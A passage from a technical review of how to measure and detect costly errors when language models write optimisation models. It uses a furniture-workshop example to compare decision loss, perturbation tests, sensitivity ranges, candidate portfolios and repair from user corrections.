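A benchmark needs a rule for choosing between tied plans, because when the table profit is read as 60, the loss can be anywhere from 0 to 600 depending on which tied plan is chosen. Baek and colleagues use the tied decision with the lowest true value for their worst-case ratio and a fixed tie-breaking rule for their average.

An evaluator can find the worst tied plan by solving one more problem, which minimises the true value among all plans that reach the reported value. Scoring this plan makes the result independent of the solver, so it is better for comparing language models. The plan the solver returned better shows what a particular user would have lost.

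Dividing the loss by the optimum fails when the optimum is close to zero. Suppose the workshop also pays fixed costs of 2,590, so its best possible profit is 10. A plan that loses 600 now loses 6,000% of the optimum, although the mistake costs the workshop the same amount of money as before. Liu and colleagues' special rule applies only when the reference value is exactly zero, so it would not help here.

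*OptiMind* adds 1 to the denominator when it compares reported values. The same adjustment makes this loss about 5,450% if the accounts are in single units of money and 59% if they are in thousands.

*Adaptive Conditional Residual Sampling for Spectral Risk Optimisation under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) uses a scale on which the best known decision scores 0 and the average random feasible decision scores 100. A random feasible plan for the workshop earns about 1,563 on average, so a loss of 600 scores 600 / (2,600 − 1,563), or 58 points. Fixed costs lower both values equally, so the score stays at 58. But random feasible plans can be hard to find when the constraints are tight.

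### Rare disasters and missing plans

An average can hide rare, large losses. If one language model loses 26 on each of 100 workshop problems and another loses 2,600 on one problem and nothing on the rest, both average 26. Over the worst 5% of problems, the first averages 26 and the second 520. A benchmark should report the average over the worst 5% alongside the overall average, but it needs many problems to do so reliably. With 20 problems in an area, as in *ConstraintBench*, the worst 5% is only one problem, so the figure would depend on a single plan.

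A crash leaves no plan to evaluate, but if the evaluator drops crashes, a language model that crashes on the hardest problems will look better than it is. Tso and colleagues count unreadable or missing answers as infeasible. Claude Opus 4.6 had 13 of these, and excluding them would have raised its share of feasible plans from 49.0% to 52.4%.

*TandemBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning decisions for teams of agents, reports regret only for feasible choices. It separately reports the shares of all outputs that were feasible, failed to complete the task or were invalid, which add up to one. Reporting separate shares also suits benchmarks of formulation errors. If a model crashes, the workshop's owner can see that it failed and go back to planning by hand, so the loss depends on how good the old plan was. Counting the crash as a loss of 2,600 would assume that the workshop shuts down.

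### Descriptions with two readings

Some descriptions have more than one defensible reference model. Suppose the owner writes that the workshop can sell "up to 70 tables and chairs". This could mean 70 of each or 70 altogether, and the best plan differs:

| Plan | Loss if the limit is 70 of each | Loss if the limit is 70 altogether |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tables, 60 chairs | 0 | 100 (ten chairs unsold) |
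| 30 tables, 40 chairs | 200 | 0 |

If the evaluator uses the lower loss in each row, both plans score zero. Scoring by the lower loss is fair to a language model that had to pick a reading. Using the higher loss favours 20 tables and 60 chairs, which is the safer choice when nobody can reach the owner.

Asking the owner would often be better. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests this in dialogues by comparing a language model with a reference planner that can ask questions but incurs a penalty for doing so. On the paper's normalised scale, 0 means the model does as well as the planner, and 1 means it does no better than it would by answering immediately.

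If the ambiguity is accidental, the benchmark's makers should remove it. Michailidis and colleagues corrected both descriptions that left out information and reference models that had unnecessary constraints. The loss calculation can expose some remaining faults, because a feasible plan that beats the reference optimum by more than rounding error proves that the optimum is wrong.

### Five errors, three scores

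The table below scores five faulty workshop programs by NL4Opt's matching formula, answer accuracy and decision loss. Chairs beyond the sales limit earn nothing, and the workshop makes fewer tables than planned if it runs out of hours. The last column averages the loss over sales limits of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 chairs, with the same error in the program each time.

| Error | Matching declarations | Answer accuracy | Decision loss, original data | Average loss, five sales limits |
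|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program prints the number of tables for both products | 1.00 | pass | 1,200 | 930 |
| Limit on chairs left out | 0.75 | pass | 0 | 120 |
| Carpentry limit left out | 0.75 | fail | 600 | 540 |
| Carpentry hours read as 90 | 0.50 | fail | 100 | 160 |
| Profits in cents, carpentry in minutes | 0.00 | fail | 0 | 0 |

The program with a perfect matching score causes the largest loss, and the one that scores zero causes none. On the original data, the two programs that pass on answer accuracy cause an average loss of 600, compared with 233 for the three that fail. These errors were hand-picked to make the measures disagree, so the table does not show how often this happens on real outputs.

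The last column also separates the missing limit on chairs from the change of units, which look equally harmless on the original data.

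## How can costly errors be found when there is no reference model?

The workshop's owner has no reference model, since an owner who had one would not need a language model to write another. The owner has only the description, the generated model, a solver and some knowledge of the business. These are not enough to calculate the decision loss, but the owner can still find likely errors and estimate or limit the resulting loss.

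### What the solver reveals

A solver reliably detects constraints that contradict each other. If the generated model requires at least 60 tables but the carpentry hours don't allow that many, the solver finds no feasible plan. It can then list an irreducible infeasible subsystem, a set of conflicting constraints that would stop conflicting if any one of them were removed. Here the set would contain the 60-table minimum and the carpentry limit.

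*ORLoopBench* turns this feedback into 5,362 repair exercises. After every change, the solver runs again and lists any remaining conflict. A small language model trained on such feedback scored 95.3% at repairing linear programs, compared with 92.4% for frontier models.

The list does not show which of the conflicting constraints is wrong. If the language model deletes the carpentry limit instead of the spurious rule, the solver returns 80 tables and the status "optimal". *ORLoopBench* reports that when language models rewrote a whole program, some of the rewritten programs were feasible but solved the wrong problem. *OptiRepair* (2026) therefore adds a second stage for supply chains. After the solver returns "optimal", this stage checks whether the plan makes operational sense. Someone has to write the rules for that check, which amounts to writing part of a reference model.

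### Changing a number and solving again

ReLoop, the system that Lian and colleagues tested on their retail problems, looks for missing parts in models that solve without trouble:

1. A language model reads the description and lists up to ten constraints that the optimisation model should contain, with the number that governs each.
2. The program changes one of these numbers drastically. It multiplies a capacity by 0.001, a demand by 100 and anything else by 0.01.
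3. The solver runs again, and the program calculates the relative change in the reported value.
4. If the value changes by less than 5%, the constraint is probably missing, and the language model tries to repair the code. A change of 5% to 30% goes into the log without a repair. A larger change, or a model with no feasible plan, counts as evidence that the constraint is there.

A similar procedure tests the objective by multiplying costs by 0.001 and revenues by 100. In the workshop, the three limits give these results:

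| Limit changed | Change in reported value, limit present | Change in reported value, limit missing |
|---|---|---|
| Carpentry, from 100 hours to 0.1 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Finishing, from 80 hours to 0.08 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Sales, from 70 chairs to 0.07 | 23% | 0% |

The last row shows what the test adds to answer accuracy, which does not detect the missing limit on chairs.

Lian and colleagues measured the contribution of each component by adding them one at a time. The table gives the percentage of programs with the right value, using the strict tolerance for RetailOpt-190:

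| Version | MAMO complex, Claude Opus 4.6 | MAMO complex, DeepSeek-V3.2 | RetailOpt-190, Claude Opus 4.6 | RetailOpt-190, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.4 | 60.1 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Adding step-by-step reasoning | 73.9 | 59.6 | 31.1 | 3.7 |
| Adding repair of crashes and infeasible models | 75.4 | 60.6 | 31.1 | 5.8 |
| Adding perturbation tests | 79.8 | 62.6 | 31.1 | 5.8 |

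For Claude on MAMO, the perturbation tests led to corrections in 11 of 203 programs and new errors in two others, a net gain of 4.4 percentage points. On RetailOpt-190 they made no difference to strict accuracy. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the remaining errors being mostly structural. A model that divides up the whole problem wrongly can still give a plausible change in value when a capacity is cut to almost nothing.

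ReLoop also undoes any repair that moves the reported value by more than 4%. This protects correct programs from bad repairs, but it can also block good repairs. Restoring the workshop's missing carpentry limit would lower the value by 19%, from 3,200 to 2,600, so ReLoop would undo the right repair. The owner would have to act on the warning instead.

### False alarms and missed errors

A correct constraint can fail the test if it is slack enough. Suppose the workshop has a storeroom for 100,000 pieces of furniture, and the generated model includes that limit. Cutting the limit to a thousandth leaves room for 100 pieces, still more than the 80 the workshop can finish. The value therefore does not change, and ReLoop warns that the constraint is missing.

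Li and Hai prove that no threshold solves this problem. Some correct models fail at any threshold above zero, and the test never finds anything at a threshold of zero. Their rebuilt version of the test flagged 54.9% of 326 correct models from NL4Opt and 86.8% of the models from which they had deleted a constraint. If one model in ten lacked a constraint and the rest were correct, only about 15% of the flagged models would be faulty. Li and Hai tested the detection rule without ReLoop's repair stage, and that stage may be why the false alarms did little harm in Lian and colleagues' results.

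Li and Hai's own tests check facts that hold for every correct model. For example, extra carpentry hours can never lower the best profit. The tests flagged none of the 326 correct models. But when Li and Hai ran them without a reference model, the tests also missed every deleted constraint, because the expected results then had to come from the generated model, which has no trace of what was deleted. A user must therefore choose between these tests and one that finds most omissions but raises many false alarms.

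Neither approach is good at finding wrong numbers. If the language model reads the table profit as 65, multiplying that figure by 100 still changes the optimal value greatly, so the optimisation model passes ReLoop's test and the workshop loses 600. Lian and colleagues list coefficients of the wrong size among the errors their method cannot detect. They also warn that the same language model writes the program and lists the constraints to test, so it can miss the same sentence both times.

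Li and Hai's "exchange" test finds some wrong coefficients by swapping all the data for two interchangeable products. If there were no limit on chairs, swapping the profits and hours of tables and chairs would only change their names, and the optimal value would stay at 2,600. If the code wrongly multiplied the table profit by ten, the reported value would be 20,000 before the swap and 24,000 after it. Tests of this kind found 39% of the coefficients that Li and Hai had made ten times too large. They do not find numbers that the language model copied wrongly, because the swap moves the wrong number along with the rest. However, Li and Hai's system also checks that every extracted number appears in the description, which would expose the 65 unless it also appeared elsewhere in the text.

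A second language model can also review the first one's work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 5,769 optimisation models written by a small Qwen model and rejected 96.5% of those with a wrong value, but it also rejected 35.6% of those with the right value. In a smaller test with known answers, most of the errors it wrongly reported were missing whole-number requirements that the reference models did not impose either.

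*ORSMT* (2026) reports that 1,090 of 1,109 provably wrong models, which allowed plans they should have ruled out, passed ReLoop. The paper calls these "execution passes", so they may reflect only ReLoop's first check, that the program runs and returns a plan, and not the perturbation tests.

### Which numbers the owner should check

A flag from any of these tests says nothing about what the error would cost. Sensitivity ranges do, because they show how wrong a number can be before the plan changes. For the plan of 20 tables and 60 chairs, the owner would need to confirm the following:

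| Number in the generated model | What the owner must confirm |
|---|---|
| Profit on a table, 40 | It lies between 30 and 60 |
| Profit on a chair, 30 | It lies between 20 and 40 |
| Limit on chairs, 70 | It is at least 60 |
| Carpentry hours, 100 | It is exact: each hour left out costs 10 |
| Finishing hours, 80 | It is exact: each hour left out costs 20 |

An owner with little time should check the finishing hours first. They can answer the question about the table profit from memory. They should also check the hours per table and chair carefully, since both hour limits are binding.

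The ranges are calculated from the generated model and can expose errors in it. If the language model wrongly sets the profit per table to 65, the solver returns a plan of 50 tables, which is best only if a table earns more than 60. An owner who knows that a table earns roughly 40 will see the problem without reading any code.

Each range assumes that the other numbers are right, but the owner can also calculate the maximum loss when several profits are uncertain. Suppose a table earns between 30 and 55 and a chair between 25 and 35, both within the tabulated ranges. The worst case for the plan is 55 and 25, when making 50 tables would earn 2,750 and the plan earns 2,600. The plan can therefore lose at most 150 if the constraints are right. If quantities must be whole numbers, solvers do not usually supply such ranges, so the user has to change the numbers and solve again.

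This check does not catch a missing constraint. If the model omits the carpentry limit, the solver returns 80 tables, which is the best plan whenever a table earns more than a chair. The owner would confirm that a table earns more and approve a plan that needs 160 hours of carpentry.

Gurobi's *Testing*, a page of advice for people who use language models to write optimisation models, suggests trying plans whose results the user already knows. If the workshop made 20 tables and 60 chairs last month and earned 2,600, the generated model should allow that plan and give it that value. If the model wrongly sets the table profit to 65, it gives 3,100 instead, and if it wrongly limits carpentry to 90 hours, the plan is infeasible. The owner can also try a plan that is clearly impossible, such as 80 tables, which a model without the carpentry limit would allow.

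Once the workshop has carried out the new plan, comparing the takings with past results also gives a minimum for the decision loss. If takings fall from 2,600 to 2,000 and nothing else has changed, the loss is at least 600, because the workshop could have repeated last month's plan.

### Several candidate models

A language model often writes a different formulation each time someone asks, so a user can collect several and compare them. *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* (Straitouri, Kim and Tambe, 2026, listed by ICML 2026) proposes a rule for choosing which formulations to show to a person. A "generator" writes many candidates, each with a known probability of being generated, and an "evaluator" ranks them. The rule builds a portfolio by adding candidates from the top of the ranking until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − α, where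 the user chooses α.

Suppose α is 0.2 and the evaluator ranks four candidates whose probabilities are 30%, 40%, 15% and 15%. The first two add up to 70% and the first three to 85%, so the portfolio contains three.

The guarantee concerns coverage. If the portfolio has k candidates, coverage is the share of them that a human expert would also rank among the best k. The result depends on which of two assumptions holds:

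- If the evaluator ranks the candidates exactly as the expert would, the coverage is 1.
- If the generator never gives a worse candidate a higher probability than a better one, and α is below 0.5, the coverage is greater than (1 − 2α)/k, however bad the evaluator is.

The second guarantee ensures only that at least one of the expert's top k candidates is in the portfolio. Multiplying both sides of its inequality by k shows that the number of shared candidates is greater than 1 − 2α, and that number must be whole. In a portfolio of five, the only shared candidate could be the expert's fifth choice, and nothing ensures that even the expert's first choice is correct.

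Even without either assumption, the portfolio must include any candidate with a probability above α, because the excluded candidates have a total probability of at most α. A correct model that the generator writes 30% of the time would be included at α = 0.2 even if the evaluator ranked it last. However, Straitouri and colleagues treat each text as a separate candidate, so two wordings of the same optimisation model split its probability.

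The test of the method covered 25 problems. GPT-5.4-nano wrote and ranked 50 candidates for each, and the larger GPT-5.4 scored them with access to the reference solution. The lowest score in a portfolio was consistently higher than the lowest score in a random selection of the same size. This supports the method for users who might pick the worst candidate they are offered, but the scores are a language model's judgements and do not measure the loss from any plan.

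### Testing each plan under the other models

Straitouri and colleagues leave the final choice to the decision-maker. To inform that choice, the decision-maker can calculate what each candidate's plan would lose if another candidate were right. Suppose the workshop has three candidate models. Model A is correct, model B has a table profit of 65, and model C has only 90 hours of carpentry. If the hours run out, the workshop makes fewer tables.

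| Plan | Loss if A is right | Loss if B is right | Loss if C is right | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 tables, 60 chairs | 0 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| B: 50 tables, no chairs | 600 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| C: 10 tables, 70 chairs | 100 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The owner doesn't know which model is right, but the first plan has the smallest possible loss, at 150. The table also helps the owner decide what to check. The owner needs to know the profit on tables to choose between A and B, and a mistake there could cost 600. Choosing between A and C requires knowing the carpentry hours, where a mistake costs only 100.

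A vote on the reported values would not help here, since the three models all give different values (2,600, 3,250 and 2,500). Voting can also exaggerate disagreement, because models with table profits of 50 and 55 give different values but the same plan.

If one of the candidates is right, the largest loss in a plan's row is the most that plan can lose. This bound fails when all the candidates share an error. If every candidate sets the profit per table at 65, they all recommend 50 tables and every calculated loss is zero, but the workshop still loses 600. Agreement is weak evidence when the candidates come from the same language model and the same description, especially if the owner forgot to mention a limit.

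Li and Hai's results suggest that shared failures are common on hard problems. They collected eight candidates per problem from the small Qwen model. At least one candidate matched the reference value on 50.6% of the NL4Opt problems, but only 14.1% of the complex MAMO problems. The NL4Opt figure was 87.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so no candidate matched on about one problem in eight. Some of these failures may come from unreadable outputs or faulty reference answers, and a wrong value does not always mean a bad plan.

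### Learning from corrected plans

When users change a plan before carrying it out, their corrections contain information about what the optimisation model lacks. *TACIT* uses this information to repair the model. For each past data set, it takes the solver's plan and the plan the user chose instead. It then searches for a formulation that makes the user's plan optimal or nearly optimal, and the rejected plan worse.

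One correction rarely identifies the error. Suppose the model without the carpentry limit proposes 80 tables, and the owner changes it to 20 tables and 60 chairs. The true carpentry limit would explain the change, but so would a rule allowing at most 20 tables. If the finishing hours later rise to 90, the true limit leads to 15 tables and 70 chairs, while the false rule leads to 20 tables and 70 chairs, which need 110 hours of carpentry.

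*TACIT* combines two kinds of search to find a rule that holds for new data:

- An optimisation program looks for a simple inequality that all the users' plans satisfy and some of the model's plans violate. A language model then tidies and generalises it. For example, it might round a coefficient of 0.98 to 1, or extend a rule found for one warehouse to all of them.
- A language model suggests a missing structure, such as a penalty for long delivery routes, and leaves the numbers blank. An optimisation program fills them in from the corrections.

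After either step, the system also adjusts the objective, and it keeps a change only if the new formulation explains more of the users' decisions.

*TACIT* was tested on 38 faulty formulations, with 128 past decisions for each. A repair counted as a success only if its plans for all 256 new data sets were feasible and within 1% of the best value under the true model. Few other studies in this field use such a limit on decision loss. For comparison, the same language models were asked to rewrite the faulty program directly from examples of rejected and corrected plans.

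| Language model | Successful runs, language model alone | Successful runs, *TACIT* | Solved in at least one of five runs, language model alone | Solved in at least one of five runs, *TACIT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.5% | 45.3% | 31.6% | 63.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.0% | 55.3% | 36.8% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.8% | 64.2% | 60.5% | 78.9% |

The highest figure, 78.9%, means that at least one of five runs succeeded on 30 of the 38 formulations. A user without the true model could not be sure which run had succeeded, so the 64.2% figure is a better guide to what a single repair would achieve.

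Both kinds of search contributed, but the search for missing structures contributed more. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it succeeded in 41.1% of runs on its own, compared with 17.9% for the search for inequalities alone and 45.3% for the two together. When the language model had to guess the numbers in the missing structures, the success rate of that search fell to 21.1%.

The method needs a record of many decisions, so it is better suited to a model that a firm runs every day than to one written for a single decision. The method also assumes that the users' plans are the best available. When these plans were up to 5% worse than the best, the success rate fell by 4.8 percentage points.

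Silent failures can violate this assumption far more severely. *TACIT* treats a plan that the user leaves unchanged as a good one that the repaired model should also recommend. If the owner follows the plan for 50 tables without objecting, *TACIT* counts this as evidence that the misread profit was right.
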